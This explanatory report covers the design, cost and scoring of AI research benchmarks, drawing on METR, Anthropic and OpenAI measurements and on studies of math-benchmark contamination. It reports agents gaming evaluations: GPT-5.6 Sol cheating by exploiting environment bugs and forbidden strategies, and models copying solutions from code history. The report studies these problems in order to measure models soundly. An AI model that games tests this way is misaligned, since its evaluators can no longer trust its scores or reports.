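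Leaked answers can add to these faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the code history. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, it recalled an unstated requirement from the software's release notes. A task that can't be solved from its instructions can therefore end up testing memory.

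These percentages don't predict the fault rate of new machine learning tasks. A team with ten tasks can spend much more time on each than a team with hundreds. But experts had already reviewed all three benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts had examined each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair tests and unclear descriptions. The audited problems also came with answers that reviewers could compare with the tests, while builders of new research tasks have to produce those answers themselves.

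### How to score runs that cheated

When evaluators discover that an agent has used a loophole, they have to decide how to count the run. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly in three runs, failing honestly in three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count the four cheating runs as failures, 50% if they discard them, and 70% if they count them as successes.

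METR faced this choice in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
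| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest, although all three use the same runs. The suite has few tasks that can distinguish between such long horizons. The Decoder notes that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and discarding the cheating runs left METR without data for several informative long tasks.

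Each way of handling cheating runs can bias the results. Counting a cheating run as a failure can underestimate an agent that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for a long task when the agent may have done something much easier. Discarding the run avoids bias only if the agent would have done about as well without cheating in those runs as it did in the others. If an agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs makes it look more capable than it is.

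METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

A builder should choose the main scoring rule before seeing the results, and also report the scores under the other rules and the number of cheating runs. Closing the loophole and repeating the task is better still, because honest attempts can then replace the disputed ones. The builder should repeat every run of the affected task, since repeating only the runs that cheated would give the agent a second chance only where it cheated. Cheating that nobody detects still counts as success under all three rules.

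## What construction costs

Solving a task blind, timing people on it and repairing its scorer all take skilled labour, which usually costs more than the computing. Only some of this labour grows with the task's length. A person needs twenty times as long to attempt a forty-hour task as a two-hour one, but the scorer may take no longer to write.

| Part | What the builder pays for | Growth with task length |
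|---|---|---|
| Idea and specification | Choosing the problem, outlining a solution and deciding how to score it | Mostly fixed |
| Implementation | Preparing the data, code, scorer and environment | Mostly fixed, though longer tasks often need more material |
| Reference solution | An expert's work, including ideas that fail | Grows with length, and with the quality of the starting solution |
| Quality assurance | A tester's attempt, trial runs by agents and someone to read the transcripts | Roughly proportional |
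| Human baselines | Several people's attempts | Proportional |
| Compute | Graphics cards for all these attempts | Proportional if training fills the time |
| Repair | Fixing faults and repeating the affected runs | Fixed for the fix, proportional for the repeats |

The cost of the reference solution is the hardest to estimate. METR (2026) estimated from the NanoGPT speedrun that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this is about 16 hours of work at an assumed $150 an hour. The figure for hours comes from interviews with two of the speedrun's most active contributors and from a language model's estimates. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

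At that rate, a reference solution 5% faster than the current record would cost about $12,500. A builder can avoid most of this expense by weakening a good solution to make the starting solution, much as ResearchGym removed each paper's method.

### What buyers have paid

METR offered task developers a bounty of $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete their task, according to the *Introduction* to its guide for them. It paid out over $100,000, enough for about 330 task-hours at that rate, and closed the bounty to new submissions in November 2024. It then invited people to apply for contract work, according to METR's *Pausing the Bounty*, which gives no rates.

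METR did not count time spent waiting for a model to train, and it could pay less for repeated steps or steps nobody had tested. Especially good tasks could earn up to 50% more. The author and the QA tester shared the payment, so if an eight-hour task took its author 20 hours and the tester 8, the $2,400 came to about $86 an hour. METR waived the full QA run for tasks with existing evidence that they were fair, such as homework the author had once completed.

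Paying by task length gives people a reason to overstate it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that the contributor had to recruit a tester, and that both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they reported honestly but remains uneasy about the incentive. Nobody completed a successful baseline of that task, so METR had little else to base its estimate on. Its dataset lists 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one.

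One of METR's researchers told the contributor that METR had also spent over $150,000 on baselines, not counting the bounty or the software for running them. METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars, because good new tasks are so expensive.

AI developers buy many more tasks for training than for evaluation. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for an article that appeared by early 2026, and several of them said that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A task can cost $20,000, for instance if it is an especially complex software task, but this is rare. Two founders said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. An evaluator who wants to keep a task secret would need an exclusive deal, which would cost $800 to $10,000 if the usual range is for non-exclusive tasks.

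The seller may also have to build the software the agent works in. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Hundreds of tasks can share one copy, so a $300,000 copy shared by 300 tasks might add only $1,000 to the cost of each.

These prices are a loose guide to the cost of research tasks, because most of the market is for coding and office work. AI developers have the expertise to write AI research tasks themselves, which Barber and Denain give as one reason for building them in-house. Tasks built in-house have no public price.

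Mechanize, which sells training tasks, argues that buyers should spend more on each one. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate that a developer would soon spend $2,400 on computing for each task. They assume that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens. This costs $480 per training run, and they assume the task is used in five runs. They conclude that paying only $100 for the task would waste that compute.

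The estimate depends on a forecast that attempts would become five times as long within a year. With the attempt length of 100,000 tokens that Mechanize observed in August 2025, the same calculation gives $480 for all five training runs. The estimate also uses the retail price of Grok 4, which may be well above what a developer pays to run its own model. A bad task wastes computing, but that doesn't mean a developer should spend as much on the task as on the computing.

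### A budget for one eight-hour task

A task that takes a person eight hours on one H100 graphics card would cost $6,240 to build, before repairs. At METR's old rate, the task and its QA run cost $2,400. Three people then attempt the task for eight hours each as baselines, which costs $3,600 at an assumed $150 an hour. The baselines, the QA run and eight runs of the reference solution use 96 GPU-hours, which cost $240 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. The estimate excludes labour for the reference solution, so it best fits a builder who already has a good solution and makes the task by weakening it.

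Published figures can replace two of the assumptions. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on machine learning research tasks, values the experts' time at their average pay of $119 an hour. METR pays its participants at least $50 an hour, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

Many buyers now pay more than $2.50 an hour for the graphics card. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news article, cites Silicon Data figures that put H100 rental at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn Data for a 35% rise since January. On 1 October the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices; Peers IREN, CRWV Jump As Well*.

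| Item | First estimate | With published rates |
|---|---|---|
| Task and QA run, 8 task-hours | $2,400 at $300 | $2,400 at $300 |
| Three baselines, 24 hours | $3,600 at $150 | $2,856 at $119 |
| Compute, 96 GPU-hours | $240 at $2.50 | $432 at $4.50 |
| Total | $6,240 | $5,688 |

The next table starts from $5,688 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | New total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
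| Participants earn $50 an hour | $4,032 | −$1,656 |
| Participants earn $150 an hour | $6,432 | +$744 |
| A GPU-hour costs $2.50 | $5,496 | −$192 |
| The task earns METR's full 50% bonus | $6,888 | +$1,200 |
| Three successful baselines take six attempts | $8,652 | +$2,964 |
| Every run needs eight graphics cards | $8,712 | +$3,024 |

The participants' hourly pay affects the total cost far more than the hourly price of a GPU. Raising pay from $50 to $150 an hour adds $2,400, while raising the GPU price from $2.50 to $4.50 an hour adds $192. The number of attempts and the number of GPUs can matter more than either rate.

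Six attempts for three successes is realistic for a long task with a pass mark, given how often people failed the longer tasks that Kwa and colleagues timed. A task that asks for the best possible score in eight hours wastes fewer attempts, because even a poor result is a valid baseline. But three people may be too few for such a task, since *TasteVal* found a large variance in its experts' performance.

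Thorough testing could nearly double the budget. Sixty trial runs would probably reveal a loophole that agents find 5% of the time. At eight GPU-hours each, the runs would cost $2,160, not counting the charge for the model. Paying someone $119 an hour to read the transcripts, at 20 minutes each, would add $2,380 and bring the total to $10,228.

Builders should do this testing before they pay for baselines. If a later repair changes the task, even one that takes an engineer only an hour, the old baselines may no longer be comparable with the agents' scores. Three new baselines would cost $2,964, including compute.

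Nearly all of these costs rise with the length of the task. At the same rates, a 160-hour task would cost about $114,000 before repairs, including $48,000 for the task itself and $57,120 for three baselines. Even at METR's minimum pay, a single baseline would cost $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks of several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs. Estimating the human time, as METR does for most of its longest tasks, would be much cheaper.

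### Whether model-written tasks are cheaper

Language models can write tasks for a tiny fraction of these prices. Generators such as SandMLE and DiscoGen make each additional task cheap, and MLE-Smith's tasks cost an average of $0.78 each. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing training tasks, reports a cost of $4.81 to $27.69 per usable task, depending on the agent and including the cost of rejected tasks.

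Higher spending did not reliably produce better tasks. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal quality scores, 0.184 and 0.177, but one cost 2.3 times as much per usable task as the other. Raising Kimi K3's session limit from the default to 180 minutes multiplied its total cost by 3.4 and its number of usable tasks by about three, so each still cost around $12. Each usable task also took about four hours of running time, mostly on failed attempts.

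Checking accounts for much of the remaining cost. Barber and Denain's interviewees named maintaining quality at larger scale as the main bottleneck. One founder said that it is hard to manage experts and control the quality of their work, but not especially hard to find them. Another interviewee, a researcher at an AI company, asked how a buyer can tell whether contractors have just used a language model and whether anyone has really verified the tasks.

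Checking can quickly become the main expense. If an expert paid $119 an hour spends an hour reviewing each of ten model-written tasks and keeps four, the review costs about $298 per task kept. Writing all ten costs only $12 to $69 per task kept.

For the eight-hour research task, the saving is an even smaller share of the total. If a model writes the task for $28 and a tester on $119 an hour does the eight-hour QA run for $952, the two cost $980 instead of $2,400. The baselines and compute cost the same, so the total falls from $5,688 to $4,268, or by 25%. Having a model write the tasks therefore helps a developer who needs thousands of training tasks without baselines much more than an evaluator who needs ten tasks with them.

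### Building against running

The builder pays to construct a task once, and again to replace a task that is no longer usable, but pays to run agents at every evaluation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of several research benchmarks. PaperBench asks agents to replicate 20 conference papers from scratch. The last column divides the total cost by the number of attempts.

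| Benchmark | One evaluation | Total | Per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 tasks, once each | $140–$840, graphics cards only | $20–$120 |
| ResearchGym | 5 tasks, three times each | $540–$1,260 | $36–$84 |
| MLE-bench | 75 competitions, once each | About $5,500 | About $73 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers, once each, with grading | About $9,500 | About $475 |

One attempt is much cheaper than building a task, but evaluators need many attempts. Running ten models eight times each takes 80 attempts, which would cost about $5,900 at MLE-bench's rate and $38,000 at PaperBench's. Running the eight-hour task could therefore cost anywhere from slightly more than building it to several times as much.

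Some of these figures are already out of date. Hugging Face assumed $2.50 for an H100-hour. At $4.50, the GPUs for one pass through RE-Bench would cost $252 to $1,512. The MLE-bench and PaperBench figures are for o1-preview and o1, and a current agent may use far more tokens or cheaper ones. An evaluator's budget can matter more than any of these prices. In its speedrun experiment, METR let each agent run spend up to $10,000, which is more than the eight-hour task cost in total before testing.

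Evaluators have few ways to cut running costs without changing what they measure. On question benchmarks, a small subset of the questions can rank models in nearly the same order using 100 to 200 times less computing. On agent benchmarks, Hugging Face reports a reduction of only 2 to 3.5 times, from keeping only the tasks that past agents passed 30–70% of the time. Hugging Face knows of no general method for benchmarks in which the agent trains models. A version of PaperBench that never runs the agent's code costs less than half as much, but it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

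Agents are also becoming cheaper than people for the same work. The Decoder reports that in the speedrun experiment, agents were better value than people only up to a budget limit, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. On four tasks in *TasteVal*, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the human experts at lower cost, including the cost of its computing. Redwood Research found that the longer tasks models complete are not especially expensive, but this leaves out failed attempts, which an evaluator also has to pay for. Redwood also notes that models probably succeed mainly on the longer tasks that happen to be cheap.

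## Whether novel tasks still resemble real research

A task is representative to the extent that performance on it predicts performance in real research. Task builders change a good deal about research to make a task novel, affordable and easy to score, so an agent that costs less than a person on a test may not cost less in a research project. Familiar data, methods and tools can contaminate a task, but researchers work with them every day, so removing them can make the task more novel but less representative.

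### Where METR's demands collide

In its guide, METR asks for tasks that are novel but also as natural as possible. It wants much of the difficulty to come from mundane problems, such as a faulty Python environment, untidy data or unhelpful search results, and less from one tricky puzzle. Ideally, the task also has no artificial restrictions, since a real agent could use the internet.

Novelty and realism conflict most directly over internet access. Researchers search the web for earlier work, but METR prefers to give agents local or archived copies. An archive excludes solutions published later, but it also means the agent doesn't have to sort through thousands of irrelevant pages.

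METR's interpreter for an invented language is novel, but it risks being weird in a way that unfairly confuses the agent, which METR also warns against. New code written for a task is usually too tidy to cause the mundane problems of real research.

Some differences between these tasks and real research are unrelated to novelty. METR prefers tasks that run on one virtual machine, are scored automatically and need no human involvement. These features make evaluations cheap and repeatable but exclude large training runs and conversations with colleagues.

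A task can also be both novel and natural. METR suggests replacing a mathematics olympiad with a difficult bug that someone found in a personal programming project. The bug is real, and if the programmer never published it, it has no public solution. But the task builder can't choose how hard the bug is, and still has to write a scorer.

### Which simplifications flatter the agent

Built tasks usually differ from research in six ways. Most of the differences make agents look better than they are, but not all.

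| Feature of the task | How it makes the agent look | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clear objective | Better | The agent doesn't have to work out what would count as success |
| Quick feedback | Better | It can try many variants and keep the best |
| Small scale | Usually better | A method only has to work on a small model |
| Clean code | Better or worse | The agent avoids hidden faults, but gains less from being able to read a large codebase quickly |
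| No choice of question | Better | It can't waste its budget on a poor question |
| No literature | Worse | It can't use the papers that a real agent would search |

The evidence is strongest for objectives and questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in choosing goals. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. Some of them described developing ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, so this gap may be narrowing.

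A benchmark that uses only small models can overstate how well a method works at production scale, as an experiment at Anthropic shows. Working with small models, agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

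Clean code is the least predictable of the six. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. A test on a tidy codebase of a few files would not have shown that advantage.

### A 52-fold speed-up and a twofold acceleration

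Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up was about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

Anthropic's overall progress has accelerated much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,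 the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If that means 80% of the additional 0.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

The 52 is a ratio of run times for one program, while the 1.9 is a ratio of rates of progress. Making all its training 52 times faster would give Anthropic a large one-time advantage, but its models would not necessarily keep improving 52 times as fast.

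The size of the speed-up also depends on how slow the original code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up, and considers the comparison between models and with a person more informative. The gap between Claude and the researcher also looks smaller on a logarithmic scale. The researcher's 4-fold speed-up is equivalent to halving the run time twice, and Claude's 52-fold speed-up to halving it 5.7 times, which is slightly less than three times as many halvings.

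A third reason is that making code faster is only part of research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when one part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on that part, and *s* is how much faster it becomes. Suppose AI does half of a research team's work 52 times as fast. The overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/52), or 1.96 times. Raising 52 to 1,000 would increase it only to 2.00. The example is generous because the 52 in Anthropic's test refers to computer time, not researchers' time. Anthropic reports that its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, which is a bottleneck of this kind.

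Other measures from Anthropic fall between the two figures.

| Measure | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Training-code exercise, April 2026 | About 52 times | Run time before and after the model's changes |
| Staff estimates, METR's assessment | About 12 times, on average | Productivity with the best internal model and without AI |
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Lines of code per day, compared with 2024 |
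| Staff estimates, March 2026 | About 4 times, at the median | Output with Mythos Preview and without AI |
| Capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Growth in benchmark scores, compared with earlier growth |

Anthropic thinks the code figure almost certainly overstates productivity, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below 4 times. But the lowest figure in the table, 1.9, doesn't directly measure research either. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If models are improving more slowly at other work, even 1.9 is too high.

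Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The cause is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Both could be right, since AI companies also spend money on staff and experiments.

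### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) offers a more direct comparison. It reports how often OpenAI's agents completed researchers' tasks without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, takes this as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate. He points out that the agents succeeded on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that between January and July they reached 80% success at a task length of about 15 minutes.

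Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of three hours on METR's benchmark. Naam estimated a four-hour horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from its score on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. That estimate is 16 times the figure from OpenAI's own work.

OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, reports that the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam now put the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, which had released similar data. His benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. He suggests that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because a program must be able to judge success.

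Several differences between the measurements could make these gaps look larger than they are. METR times people with general skills, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, the gaps would shrink to about 3 and 4 times. The benchmark horizons are also extrapolated from an index rather than measured on METR's tasks. Naam acknowledged in September that the measurements were not directly comparable.

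The size of the gap also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. Real assignments are sometimes ambiguous or impossible, while benchmark builders try to remove such tasks. If one assignment in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but on only 56% of them to reach 50%. Naam adjusted OpenAI's November figure to account for such assignments. At the 50% level, the gap looks smaller even without an adjustment. OpenAI's agents came close to 50% on tasks of two to four hours, and METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about three to six times as long. The true gap may be larger, because OpenAI's agents in October probably included newer models. METR also did not consider its own figure robust.

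The results also depend on what researchers delegate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. At these rates, a mix of nine monitoring tasks to one coding task would give an overall success rate of about 74%, and the reverse mix would give about 30%. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement since March. A researcher may also step in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded.

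Anthropic reports a much higher success rate on open-ended work, 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, because Anthropic used Claude to judge whether coding sessions had succeeded without corrections and didn't group tasks by how long they would take a person. The increase suggests that difficulties with loosely specified work can shrink quickly.

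Others expect research to follow the same path as mathematics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics current models excel at, because persistence uncovers many easy gains. The comparison is most convincing for research where success can be tested quickly and reliably, and less so where a small-scale result may fail at large scale. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting.

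### Testing whether a task is representative

A builder can start by asking researchers how closely a task resembles their own recent work. Separate ratings for feedback, code and choice of question are more useful than one rating for realism, because they show what to change. A builder could copy the rating procedure in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which was used to measure how much each of an agent's attempts at a Kaggle problem differed from its earlier ones. Three trained people independently rated 300 attempts on a five-point scale, with an example for each point. Their agreement was 0.72 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-5's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.73, so a model could rate further attempts.

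A task that looks like research to an expert may still not predict anything, and may reward the wrong behaviour. Bhushan and colleagues found that agents' solutions to ten past competitions were more novel than those of human medal winners but performed worse. Zhang and colleagues likewise found a poor match between how innovative a language model judged solutions to be and how well they worked.

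A stronger test is to compare several agents' scores on the task with their results on real projects. The agents should come from about the same time, because almost any two abilities that improve with each new model will be strongly correlated across several years of models. Even when the correlation is perfect, the levels of performance can differ widely. For example, agents might score 60%, 70% and 80% on the task but 5%, 10% and 15% on real projects. The builder should also assign some real projects to agents at random, so that researchers don't delegate only the projects they expect agents to complete.

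Past projects can supply test items with known outcomes. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had chosen a poor direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

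Anthropic selected moments where the researchers had made mistakes, so these figures don't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% of comparisons. Anyone building tasks from past projects should therefore sample good decisions as well as bad ones.

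### A ladder of variants

A builder can find out which simplification matters by making a series of task variants, each adding one realistic feature to the one before. Suppose the first task is to halve the training time of a small image classifier without losing accuracy. In the invented results below, the agent has 40 runs at each variant, and ten experts attempt each one.

| Variant | What it adds | Agent's success | Experts' success |
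|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: a clean script, a stated target and unlimited scoring | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | Only three scored submissions | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | The script becomes part of a large private library | 55% | 70% |
| 4 | The instruction is only to reduce a team's training bill, and its records show that the classifier causes most of the cost | 25% | 70% |
| 5 | The method must also work on a model ten times as large | 15% | 50% |

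The agent and the experts differ most at variant 4, where the agent's success falls by 30 points and the experts' does not change. The first task seems to have made the agent look more capable than it is, mainly because it specified what to work on. At variant 5 the experts do worse as well, so that step may just be harder for everyone.

The builder needs the experts' results to make this distinction, but ten attempts are too few to make it reliably. The agent's drop at variant 4 has a standard error of about 10 points, and the experts' change has one of about 20. Fifty eight-hour expert attempts would cost $47,600 at $119 an hour. It would be better to run the agent on every variant first, then spend the same money on 25 expert attempts at each of the two variants on either side of the largest drop. That would reduce the standard error of the experts' change to about 13 points.

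The order of the steps can affect the result. A vague instruction may do little harm in a short script but a lot in a large library. Adding the vague instruction directly to variant 1 would show whether it causes the drop by itself.

Each variant also has to stay novel, so the library should be private, and any literature the builder adds should be a fixed collection that doesn't contain the answer. The most realistic variant is a real unpublished project, such as those used by Kirgis and colleagues.

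### When failure on an artificial task is informative

METR defends simplified tasks. It wants tasks where success would be scary or failure would be comforting. If an agent can't speed up a short, clean script with a clear target and instant feedback, it probably can't do the same in a messy library that has neither. A task can therefore give a useful upper limit on ability even if it doesn't closely resemble research.

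This inference holds only if every simplification helps the agent. Invented languages, missing literature and banned tools can make a task harder than the real work. An agent that fails to write a training program in an invented language may succeed in Python, which a real project would use. The ladder can test for this. If adding a realistic feature raises the agent's success rate, failure on the simpler variant does not set an upper limit.

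Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their seven research competitions. They gave GPT-4o ideas from leading papers and top contestants' reports, which a real researcher could have read. Its average score fell from 5.4% to 3.5% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. It improved on three competitions, got worse on three and stayed the same on one. A lack of ideas was therefore not the main reason for its low scores. Current agents are much better at implementing ideas, so they might gain far more from being given them.

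The agent must also have made a real attempt for its result to reflect its ability. METR warns that a safety-trained model may refuse a task that looks dangerous, and a refusal is not evidence of what the model can do. The number of attempts matters too, because a developer who can run an agent hundreds of times and recognise a good result needs only an occasional success.

Even strong evidence that an agent fails these tasks is reassuring only about research done without people. The Indian Express reports that human researchers remain in control at Anthropic, and that much of the acceleration in research comes from their use of AI as an assistant. An agent that fails every task when it works alone could still speed up its developer's research.

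## What mathematics and coding benchmarks have shown

Builders of mathematics and coding benchmarks had to deal with public answers before builders of research tasks did, and they tried similar remedies. A program can check a number or a short piece of code in seconds, which let them test these remedies on hundreds or thousands of problems and detect effects that a few research tasks would miss. Experiments from before 2025 used models that are now obsolete, so their designs are more useful than their scores.

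### New problems that match old ones

OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write a matching set, GSM1k, to measure how much of models' success on GSM8K came from having seen its problems. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and used no language model.

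Zhang and colleagues began with 2,108 problems. People other than the writers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team kept the 1,419 problems where the two answers matched. After a quality audit, they selected 1,205 of these so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

If GSM1k were harder than GSM8K, models would score lower on it even if they had memorised nothing. "A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" therefore also reports tests of whether the two sets matched. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. With so few people, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4 problems, so this check alone could have missed a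 10% difference in difficulty.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on GSM1k. The strongest models of 2024 scored about the same on both sets. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorised answers.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, much as Chan and colleagues did for Kaggle pages. These probabilities had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the drop. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its training used a second model to grade reasoning steps, and this grading may have exposed it to correct solutions without the problems themselves.

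Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so it is no longer a safe test of new models.

### Templates and the dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is slow. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then filled in each template 50 times. This gave them 50 versions of a 100-question test, and they tested 25 models on them.

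Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The table shows five of the models, and the last column gives the drop divided by the standard deviation of the 50 scores.

| Model | Original 100 questions | Mean of 50 versions | Standard deviation | Drop in standard deviations |
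|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 | Below 0.1 |

Researchers disagree about which of these drops could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact and found that nearly all the drops were significant. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, points out that a score on 100 questions is uncertain. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88%, for example, has a standard error of about 3.2 points. In the blog post's analysis, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference, three did worse on the new versions and one did better.

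The first test does not account for the chance that the original numbers happened to suit the model. The second treats the two sets of questions as unrelated, although they share templates, so it can miss real differences. The last column of the table avoids both problems by treating the original questions as one more version of the question set. By that measure, Phi-2's drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Phi-3.5-mini's could be.

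Two of the four significant differences may also come from an error in the published results. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same mean and standard deviation on the new versions of the questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also match each other exactly on the new questions, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals.

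The new numbers also tended to be larger. In the paper's example template, a child originally had 62 toys, but the new versions allow 100 to 500. A post in ICLR Blogposts estimates that this change lowers Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums in that problem right from 86.6% to 82.1%. If the effect is similar in other templates, larger numbers could account for most of the model's 5.9-point drop.

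Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical model that accounts for the shared templates. Eight showed a significant change, but for four of them it was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for larger numbers. Five of the eight showed no significant change with any of four other prompt formats, including two that asked for Python code instead of a worked answer.

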